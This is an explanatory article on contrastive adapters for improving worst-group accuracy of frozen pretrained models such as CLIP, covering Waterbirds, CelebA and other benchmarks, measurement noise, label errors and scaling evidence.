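# Contrastive adapters for group robustness in pretrained models

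## What problem is a contrastive adapter meant to solve?

A contrastive adapter is a small neural network that transforms a large pretrained model's output before classification. Zhang and Ré (2022) proposed it in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* for classifiers that do well overall but badly on a recognisable group within their data. The usual example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures used to test whether a classifier can tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. A classifier can get more than 90% of the pictures right and still misjudge most of the waterbirds that appear on land, because it has learned to rely on the background.

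Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way. When they stopped training early, it scored 93.8% on average but 6.7% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. When they trained it to the end, it scored 97.3% on average but still only 60.0% on its worst combination.

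### Groups, averages and the worst group

A group is a subset of the data, usually a class combined with some other attribute. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups because it combines two kinds of bird with two backgrounds. The background is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the class in most of the data but does not define it. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a dataset where 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels stand on sand. A classifier can do well on this data by telling grass from sand, but it will then label a cow on sand as a camel. Groups can also arise without a spurious feature. For example, gibbons and gorillas are two groups within the class "ape", and a model may be less accurate on one of them.

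Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true class and $g$ for its group. Let $\ell$ equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $P$ is the distribution of the whole data and $P_g$ the distribution inside group $g$. Then

$$\text{average error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,g)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$\text{worst-group error} = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,g)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

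Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy are 1 minus the corresponding errors. The robustness gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. For the early-stopped network above, the gap is 87.1.

Average error weights each group's error by that group's share of the data, so a small group can have a high error without raising the average much. One example is a rule that classifies the Waterbirds training images by background alone, predicting landbird on land and waterbird on water. The group counts for these images appear in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023).

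| Group | Pictures | Share of data | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0 |

The rule ignores the birds but gets 4,555 of 4,795 pictures right, an average accuracy of 95.0%. This is higher than the 93.8% that Sagawa and colleagues report for their early-stopped bird classifier. The comparison is fair because they weight their test averages by each group's share of the training pictures. The rule's worst-group accuracy is zero, and its average accuracy drops to 50% when the four groups count equally.

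The usual training goal also gives little reward for fixing errors on a small group. A classifier that misses all 56 waterbirds on land but gets everything else right has an average accuracy of 98.8%. Learning to recognise all 56 would add 1.2 points.

### How CLIP classifies a picture it was never trained to classify

These networks all learned from the lopsided Waterbirds data, and a model trained on much broader data might avoid their problem. Zhang and Ré mostly examined CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet to predict which caption goes with which image. The encoders learned to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, so a photograph of a gull should lie near the phrase "a photo of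 a gull" in a shared space.

The vector for a picture is called its sample embedding, and the vector for a phrase naming a class is called a class embedding. To compute their cosine similarity, one scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zero-shot classification assigns a picture to the class whose embedding is most similar to its own, with no training on the task. To classify Waterbirds pictures with CLIP this way, Zhang and Ré inserted each class name into the phrase "This is a picture of a …".

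If $\hat{u}$ is the scaled sample embedding and $\hat{v}_c$ the scaled embedding of class $c$, the probability of that class is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\hat{u}^\top \hat{v}_c/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\hat{u}^\top \hat{v}_k/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all classes and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply small differences count. Say a picture has similarity 0.24 to the waterbird phrase and 0.21 to the landbird phrase. With $\tau = 0.01$ the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of about 95%. A shift of a few hundredths, which a forest in the background might supply, is enough to reverse the answer.

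CLIP also does much worse on some groups than on average. With a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, Zhang and Ré measured a zero-shot average accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. They do not say which group scored lowest, but there is good evidence that the gap comes from CLIP relying on the background. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, erased the backgrounds and ran CLIP again. Accuracy rose for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water. It fell for waterbirds on water in all three versions of CLIP they tried, which means the water had been helping CLIP classify them.

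*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models and found that the problem has not gone away as models have grown. Larger models did better on ImageNet, the standard test of general image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. On UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was only 0.05. Two models that each scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Models trained on better data also tended to do better. Those trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on that group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. This finding is useful for training new models, but it doesn't help someone who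 has to use an existing model that performs badly.

### Training something small on top

A linear probe is one of two common ways to improve a frozen model, meaning a model whose weights stay fixed. It is a linear classifier trained on the model's embeddings. The classifier discards the class phrases and learns from labelled examples how much each number in the embedding should count for each class. OpenAI reported in *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, that a linear probe raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10% but brought no average gain across seven other datasets meant to test robustness.

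An adapter keeps the class phrases and moves the pictures. It is a two-layer network that takes in a sample embedding $u$ and puts out a new one of the same length:

$$f(u) = W_2^\top\, \sigma(W_1^\top u)$$

The first layer, $W_1$, compresses the embedding into fewer numbers, $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result again. The new embedding then replaces the old one in zero-shot classification. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021) introduced this form for CLIP in *CLIP-Adapter*. They blended the adapter's output with the original embedding so that training on a handful of examples would not erase what CLIP already encoded. They sought and achieved high average accuracy from very few labels. With one labelled image per class, their adapter beat a linear probe by 53.6 points on a dataset of pet breeds. They did not study accuracy by group.

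Both tools normally learn by minimising cross-entropy. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class, so it is small when the classifier is confident and right (0.05 at a probability of 95%) and large when it is confident and wrong (3.0 at 5%). Training reduces the average loss over all examples, and the 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of them. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré found that a linear probe raised CLIP's average accuracy from 92.2% to 93.5% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%. An ordinary adapter, trained with the same loss, did much better, at 96.0% and 60.8%, but such an adapter doesn't reliably help a neglected group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it left worst-group accuracy well below that of zero-shot classification.

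A contrastive loss compares one example, the anchor, with positives, which should be close to it, and negatives, which should be far away. The loss falls as the anchor becomes more similar to the positives than to the negatives. In earlier work on unlabelled images, the positive was typically a cropped or recoloured copy of the anchor. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) uses class labels to find more positives, counting every other example of the anchor's class in the batch. This loss therefore links a picture of a gull to other pictures of waterbirds, whereas cross-entropy links it only to the class "waterbird".

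The choice of pairs matters a great deal. If a waterbird on water is paired with other waterbirds at random, about 95% of them will also be on water. These pairs share a background as well as a class, so pulling their representations together does nothing to make the network ignore the background.

### Why leave the big model alone?

Some methods for raising worst-group accuracy already worked well before 2022. Sagawa and colleagues trained their network to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, and with early stopping this raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 6.7% to 86.0%. But their method needs a group label on every training example, and it trains the entire network. Methods that don't need group labels often train two networks, using the first one's mistakes to guess the groups before training the second for the actual task. This much training is feasible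 for a ResNet-50, but Zhang and Ré considered the compute prohibitive for a very large pretrained model.

Some users could not retrain the model even if they had the money, because the company that offers it keeps the weights private. They can only send an image or text through an interface and get back an embedding, so they need a fix that works from embeddings alone. Such a fix also takes little compute, because the model only has to compute the embeddings once and every later training run can reuse them. Zhang and Ré trained a contrastive adapter on the Waterbirds embeddings in about 30 minutes on a single GPU.

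An adapter can only help if the embeddings already contain the information it needs. If CLIP's vector for a gull in a forest recorded only the forest, no network on top could recover the gull, a limit Zhang and Ré acknowledge. Dai and Joshi's results suggest that the information is often there. They trained linear classifiers on frozen CLIP embeddings for 29 attributes of celebrity faces, all unevenly spread between men and women, and gave extra weight to under-represented examples. For more than 25 of the 29, worst-group accuracy exceeded 75%. Because they used group labels, their results show that the embeddings can support this accuracy, but not how to reach it without those labels.

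In 2022, Zhang and Ré proposed training an adapter with a contrastive loss as well as cross-entropy, using pairs chosen to cut across groups. The network is close to the one in CLIP-Adapter but omits the blending step, which they tried and did not find helpful. The contrastive loss comes from Khosla and colleagues, and the way of choosing pairs is based on Correct-N-Contrast, which Zhang and Ré had published with three co-authors earlier that year. Correct-N-Contrast trains one network in the ordinary way and uses its predictions to choose pairs for training a second full network. This training draws each anchor towards examples of its own class that received a different prediction, and away from examples of other classes that received the same one. Contrastive adapting uses the frozen model's output to help choose pairs and trains only the adapter, with no group labels on the training data.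 On Waterbirds, with the same version of CLIP as before, it raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 83.7%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.4%.

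## How is worst-group accuracy measured, and on which datasets?

Zhang and Ré tested frozen models on nine datasets. In three of them, a spurious feature separates the groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. In the other six, the groups are subclasses of the data or come from different sources.

### The nine original datasets

CelebA and CivilComments also have a spurious feature. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond people from everyone else, and the spurious feature is gender, taken from the dataset's "male" label. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), 24% of the women in the training data are blond, but only 2% of the men. CivilComments is a set of online comments, some of them toxic, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or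 black. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

Zhang and Ré list four datasets whose groups are subclasses. BREEDS Living-17 and Nonliving-26 merge narrow ImageNet categories into 17 and 26 broad classes, so that gibbons and gorillas both count as apes. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use, grouped by continental region. Amazon contains positive and negative product reviews, grouped by product category. In FMoW and Amazon, however, a region or product category cuts across all the classes.

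Zhang and Ré built the last two datasets, CIFAR-10.001 and CIFAR-10.02, from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each adds a different set of new pictures that other researchers later collected for the same classes. Every class therefore has two groups, the original pictures and the new ones.

| Dataset | Classes | What separates the groups | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
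| Waterbirds | 2 | Background | 1,057 | 56 |
| CelebA | 2 | Gender | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | 2 | Identity mentioned | 4,962 | 1,003 |
| Living-17 | 17 | Subclass | 1,076 | 1,009 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | Subclass | 1,043 | 712 |
| FMoW | 62 | Region | 34,816 | 1,582 |
| Amazon | 2 | Product category | 496,127 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | 10 | Source | 1,000 | 114 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 10 | Source | 4,039 | 431 |

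For most datasets, the table compares group sizes within a class, such as the 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in CelebA. For FMoW and Amazon, it compares the sizes of whole groups across all classes.

Living-17 is nearly balanced, but Zhang and Ré describe its construction in two incompatible ways. The original benchmark trains a classifier on some subclasses and tests it on others. Zhang and Ré write that they added 5% of the images from each held-out subclass to the training data. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per category (*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, 2024), so this would leave some groups with about 65 images. They also say they pooled all the non-test images and used a random 80% for training. That gives about 1,040 images per subclass, which matches the table. Unless the table omits the added subclasses, a low score on Living-17 can't come from a shortage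 of training examples.

CivilComments has two versions. One has 16 groups, a toxic and a non-toxic group for each of the eight identities. The other merges the identities into a single "mentions an identity" category, which leaves four groups. Worst-group scores on the two versions are not comparable, because the four-group version averages over differences between identities. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), for example, an ordinarily trained model recognised 74.6% of toxic comments that mention black people but only 57.4% of those that mention Christians.

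In Zhang and Ré's setting, every group appears in the training, validation and test data. For example, the Waterbirds training set includes 56 waterbirds on land. High worst-group accuracy in this setting is not evidence that a model can generalise to groups missing from its training data, as a classifier would have to if it trained on gorillas as its only apes and then had to recognise a gibbon as an ape. The distinction is less clear for zero-shot classification, because CLIP learned from web images that nobody has sorted into groups.

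### What the later datasets add

In MetaShift, a classifier must tell cats from dogs when most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors. Unlike Waterbirds, it uses ordinary photographs. BAR has six human actions, each with a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or vaulting against the sky. It tests whether a method works for actions as well as objects, and whether it can handle six misleading settings instead of two. The original BAR test set shows the actions in places absent from the training set. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) moved 5% of the test images into the training set so that every group would appear there.

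The task in UrbanCars is to tell city cars from country cars. Each image also has two spurious features, a city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups. *ExMap* (2024) reports 4,000 training images per class. The background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes the two cues as varying independently, so of the 4,000 city cars, about 3,610 have both cues matching, 190 have only the wrong background, 190 have only the wrong object, and 10 have both wrong. UrbanCars can reveal when a method reduces reliance on one cue by increasing reliance on the other, which Waterbirds can't do because it has only one cue.

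Another weakness, which COVAR addresses, is that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the background caused it. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) first examined CounterAnimals, which divides animal photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy, with the hard set meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds. They masked regions of each picture to find which ones drove CLIP's answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share they traced to the background was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

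Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR from 50 pictures in each of 33 ImageNet categories. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 backgrounds, which made 33,000 pictures. Eleven further versions of each, with changes such as scale, viewpoint or rotation, brought the total to 396,000. When only the background changed, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, hardly at all for some categories and by more than 50 points for others. Some of this drop may come from flaws in the edited pictures. COVAR separates the effect of the background from the difficulty of the object because it shows the same object in many settings, whereas Waterbirds shows each bird on only one background. Agarwal and colleagues tested only zero-shot models on COVAR, so their results don't show whether an adapter can learn from a rare group.

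### How much of a score is chance?

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several estimates, each from a limited number of test images. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the group has $n$ test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

LaBonte and colleagues list 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and 642 waterbirds on each background in the Waterbirds test set. Each Living-17 subclass is tested on the 50 ImageNet validation images for its category. The errors below assume a true accuracy of 85%.

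| Group | Test images | Effect of one image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 0.16 points | 1.4 points |
| Blond men in CelebA | 180 | 0.56 points | 2.7 points |
| One Living-17 subclass | 50 | 2 points | 5.0 points |

Because the CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, a measured accuracy of 85% on that group is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 90%. Zhang and Ré report that a contrastive adapter beat the previous best CelebA result by 0.2 points, which is less than half of one photograph, so the two results are effectively tied. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this error, because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs. The standard deviations reported with the scores usually measure only the variation between runs.

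Taking the minimum also pushes the score down, because sampling noise makes some groups score below their true accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy is 85% on every group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 83.5% with four groups of 642 images, but about 72% with Living-17's 68 subclasses of 50 images each. The effect is negligible when one group is far behind the rest, but it grows as a method closes the gaps. Worst-group scores on Living-17 therefore understate how well a good method works, and they are not comparable with scores from a dataset with four groups.

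### Which average?

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could include many waterbirds on land in the test set. In the test and validation sets, half the birds of each class appear on land and half on water. With the training proportions, the test set would have contained fewer than 70 waterbirds on land.

A plain average over this balanced test set would describe a different population from the training data, which is why Sagawa and colleagues weight by training-set shares:

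$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,\text{accuracy}_g$$

Zhang and Ré must have done the same, because their linear probe averaged 93.5% despite scoring only 7.9% on its worst group. Every group makes up at least 11% of the test images, so a plain average could not have exceeded 90%.

The two rare groups have only 5% of the weight in this average, so most of the 2.8-point drop in the contrastive adapter's average accuracy must have come from the two common groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

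The balanced validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. Researchers use it to choose settings such as the learning rate, usually by worst-group accuracy. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, while a random sample of the training data as large as the validation set would contain about 14. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on such a sample would be harder and noisier. LaBonte and colleagues point out that a method that trains on part of the validation set also gets balanced backgrounds without having to balance them itself.

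### Wrong labels

*MaskTune* (2022) identifies two faults in Waterbirds. Some backgrounds already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird, and some landbird species were labelled as waterbirds. After correction, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 80.8% on its worst group, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original data. The corrections may not explain the whole difference, since the figures come from separate experiments. On the original labels, LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.9% by sampling the classes equally, although they also trained on half of the balanced validation set.

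In October 2026, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still listed the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as waterbirds, though all three are landbirds. A text search probably caused the errors, because Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds includes terns, and "eastern" and "western" both contain "tern". If the 200 species in the source collection have similar numbers of test pictures, these three make up about 7% of the test waterbirds. A zero-shot classifier is marked wrong for recognising them correctly, whereas an adapter can learn the mistake from its training labels. This favours the adapter, though by far less than the 47 points that contrastive adapting gained on Waterbirds.

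CelebA's problems are harder to fix, because people disagree about what counts as blond. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators independently label 1,000 of its images, and they disagreed about blond hair in 101. The dataset's own labels also conflict in 112 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, where one image is marked blond and the other is not. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found that some of the errors made by a model with 89% worst-group accuracy were on images of blond people labeled non-blond.

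The gender label is more reliable, but its errors could matter a lot for the smallest group, blond men. Wu and colleagues estimated that the label is wrong for 4.2% of the people marked male. Women in this dataset are about twelve times as likely as men to be blond. If the women wrongly marked male are blond as often as other women, they make up about half of the people labelled as blond men. This estimate is probably too high, since mislabelled women may well have shorter or darker hair than most. The true share is unknown because Wu and colleagues did not check the gender label separately for blond people.

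Correcting the labels makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones, so LaBonte and colleagues kept the original version of Waterbirds even though they knew about its errors. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but it makes the absolute scores harder to interpret.

### Do these datasets test the right thing?

*SpurLens* (2025) raises two objections to using Waterbirds to evaluate models that never trained on it. The pasted birds look unlike ordinary photographs, so a model may fail because the image is unusual rather than because of the background. The dataset's main difficulty also comes from its imbalanced training set, which a zero-shot model never sees. Both objections are fair, but neither is enough to explain the failures. *SpurLens* itself found substantial gaps in every multimodal language model it tested on Waterbirds. Dai and Joshi also found that erasing the backgrounds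 had opposite effects on matched and mismatched waterbirds, which unusual images alone would not predict.

A broader worry is that the datasets disagree about which methods are good. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. They proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across groups, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. To measure the difficulty that a spurious feature causes, they compared an ordinary model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

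$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group test labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group test labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting helps a lot, so the spurious feature was a large part of the problem. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and MetaShift 0.18. Worst-group accuracy varied much less between methods on MetaShift, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points compared with 5.3 on Waterbirds and 13.9 on CelebA. A small lead on MetaShift is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

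Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three requirements, which is the best available argument for using them. Bell and colleagues also got the same $K$ after replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes, so the dataset's usefulness doesn't depend on the original forests and lakes. However, they calculated $K$ for image datasets with a fully trained ResNet-50. $K$ depends on the model, so a frozen CLIP with an adapter could give a different value.

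Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, despite its good results. Its task links hair colour to a binary gender assigned by an outside annotator, which they consider harmful to people whom such labels describe wrongly. Researchers still use CelebA. For example, Sarridis and colleagues included it in their 2026 test of 194 models.

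## Why do pretrained models fail on some groups, and why can further training make it worse?

Pretrained models often fail on some groups, as CLIP does on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré ran zero-shot classification with 11 pretrained models: seven versions of CLIP, two of CLOOB, which also matches images to text, and two of the language model GPT-Neo for the comments and reviews. They found noticeable gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on seven of the nine datasets. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the gap was 7.9 points on CelebA, 30.8 on CIFAR-10.02, 55.6 on Waterbirds and 80.7 on Living-17. On Living-17, CLIP averaged 86.7% but scored 6.0% on the worst subclass (3 of 50 images). The paper's introduction gives 6.0% as a CelebA score, but the results tables list it under Living-17 and give 74.0% for CelebA.

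The two exceptions were FMoW and Amazon, whose groups span all the classes, so a failure on one class within a group may not show.

These results also somewhat favor the models, because Zhang and Ré tried several phrasings for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Even so, all seven CLIP and CLOOB models in their Waterbirds tables had worst-group accuracy between 24.1% and 47.0%, which is below random guessing.

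### How a model can fail on data it never trained on

CLIP's zero-shot errors on Waterbirds probably come from its original training on captioned web images. The uneven group sizes in Waterbirds can't explain them, because CLIP did not train on those images. In web photographs, gulls usually appear with the sea, which helps the model pick the right caption from thousands of others. The training task doesn't distinguish the features that define a gull from those that often appear with one. Sarridis and colleagues make the same argument about vision-language models in general, and add that zero-shot use has no later training stage that could correct the problem.

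The Living-17 failure probably has a different cause. Its groups are subclasses, and a phrase such as "a picture of an ape" may fit one kind of ape better than another. Zhang and Ré tested phrases that name the group as well as the class. On Living-17, this raised worst-group accuracy from 6.0% to 30.0%, and from 4.0% to 48.0% for ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, so much of the problem was the wording. On Waterbirds, phrases such as "a waterbird on a land background" raised the ResNet-50 version from 36.6% to 55.9%, but ViT-L/14 only from 25.7% to 27.4%. Better wording is therefore not a reliable fix when the background misleads the model.

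### Do larger models fail less?

In Zhang and Ré's results, ViT-L/14 did worse than the ResNet-50 version on the worst group of Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17, and much better on CIFAR-10.02. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Sarridis and colleagues' 2026 study covers 194 models from 16 design families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

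| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

For CelebA, which has one spurious feature instead of two, the correlation with size is between those for ImageNet and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars correlation depends somewhat on wording, and was 0.19 with a different set of 80 phrasings.

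Larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. On UrbanCars pictures, the correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the second object both match the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicts, 0.25 when only the object does, and 0.16 when both do. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stays between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four cases.

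None of this proves that size or data caused the differences, because larger models often have newer designs and better training data too. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ in size but share a family, training set, image resolution and patch size (the size of the square tiles the encoder cuts a picture into). They found 11 such sets of models, which give 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst CelebA group, it did worse in 16 pairs. The average change was −0.6 points on that group and −4.2 points on UrbanCars.

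These pairs are not enough to support Sarridis and colleagues' conclusion that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with changes ranging from −48 to +35 points. The standard deviation of the changes is about 24 points, so their average of −4.2 is easily compatible with no effect. The average fall also comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine pairs average −14.9, while the other 17 average +1.5. A safer conclusion is that a larger model may raise or lower worst-group accuracy. For example, four sizes of CLIP with the same training set scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on the worst group, in order of increasing size.

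Agarwal and colleagues got a similar result on COVAR, their collection of objects placed in many backgrounds. Three sizes of CLIP trained on the same data scored 59.7%, 60.2% and 61.6% when only the background varied. The bigger models made slightly fewer errors, but the share that came from the background stayed about the same, at 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8%.

The evidence on data quality is also weaker than it first appears. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point advantage of filtered data on UrbanCars to curation alone, but they averaged results over the models trained on each collection, and those models differ in design. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is not, allow a closer comparison because they are the same size and come from the same source. Models trained on either averaged 62.0% on the worst UrbanCars group, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered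 data did far better, at 81.1% against 52.7%. Sarridis and colleagues also made seven comparisons in which only the training set varied, and the larger and better-curated sets tended to do better. Curation probably helps, but how much depends on the spurious feature.

The evidence that patch size matters is stronger. In six of seven matched pairs of models, the one with 32-pixel patches had lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars than the one with 16-pixel patches. The average drop across all seven pairs was 6.8 points. Patch size made little difference on CelebA. Larger patches may lose detail about the car while preserving the general look of a street or a field.

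### When training on the task makes things worse

A user who can't choose a better model might expect labelled examples to help. Zhang and Ré trained linear probes and ordinary adapters on the embeddings of two versions of CLIP, and got these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | CLIP version | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Ordinary adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 7.9% | 60.8% |
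| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | 78.4% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0% | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Training raised worst-group accuracy everywhere except on CelebA and, for one linear probe, on Waterbirds. Yet on CelebA, average accuracy, the usual measure of success, rose with the ResNet-50 version from 81.9% to 94.7% for the linear probe and 94.2% for the adapter. The drops in worst-group accuracy occurred even though Zhang and Ré chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

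Average accuracy hardly suffers when a classifier ignores the 56 waterbirds on land, and the same is true of the loss that training minimises. Take a classifier that gives the right class a probability of only 5% on those 56 pictures and 95% on all the others. Its average cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{4739 \times 0.051 + 56 \times 2.996}{4795} \approx 0.086$$

Getting those 56 right with 95% confidence would lower the loss to 0.051. But the classifier could lower the loss just as much without changing any of its answers, by raising its confidence on the other 4,739 pictures from 95% to 98.4%. Ignoring the group adds 0.035 to the loss, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random.

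On CelebA the incentive is actively harmful. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 22,880 blond and 71,629 non-blond women in the training data, but only 1,387 blond men against 66,874 non-blond men. Let $h$ be what the picture shows of the hair and $s$ the person's gender label. If blond hair looks the same on men and women, then

$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h,s)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid h,s)} = \frac{P(h\mid \text{blond})}{P(h\mid \text{not blond})} \times \frac{P(\text{blond}\mid s)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid s)}$$

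The last fraction is 22,880/71,629 for women and 1,387/66,874 for men. To make the fewest errors overall, a classifier should call a woman blond once hair like hers is 3.1 times as likely among blond people as among everyone else. For a man, the ratio should reach 48. At a ratio of 10, the classifier should therefore call a woman blond but not a man with identical hair. Training that successfully minimizes total errors will make the model less likely to recognize a blond man than a blond woman with the same hair. Zero-shot CLIP has its own associations between hair and gender, but it can't adjust to these counts because it hasn't been trained on them.

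The same calculation for Waterbirds gives an even higher threshold, 62 to 1 for a waterbird on land, yet the ordinary adapter helped there. This is probably because images can give clearer evidence of bird type than of hair colour. Ducks and woodpeckers look very different, so an embedding that records the bird well can reach a high threshold. That would also explain why the linear probe failed with one version of CLIP and succeeded with the other. Hair colour shades gradually from blond to brown, and human annotators disagree about a tenth of the CelebA images, so many blond men will never reach 48 to 1, however good the embedding.

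### Giving up on the small group, or memorising it

A classifier that relies on the background may misclassify the exceptions in its training data or memorise them. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, it classified 97.6% of the training pictures correctly, but only 35.7% of the worst group, and 21.3% of that group in the test set. Without the strong penalty, it classified every training picture correctly, including waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of the worst test group, which suggests that it had largely memorised the exceptions.

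A linear probe on CelebA can only do the first. CLIP's ResNet-50 embedding has 1,024 dimensions and there are 162,770 training images, so the probe has too few parameters to memorise 1,387 blond men individually. An adapter on Waterbirds has enough parameters to memorise individual images, with about 263,000 parameters for 4,795 images.

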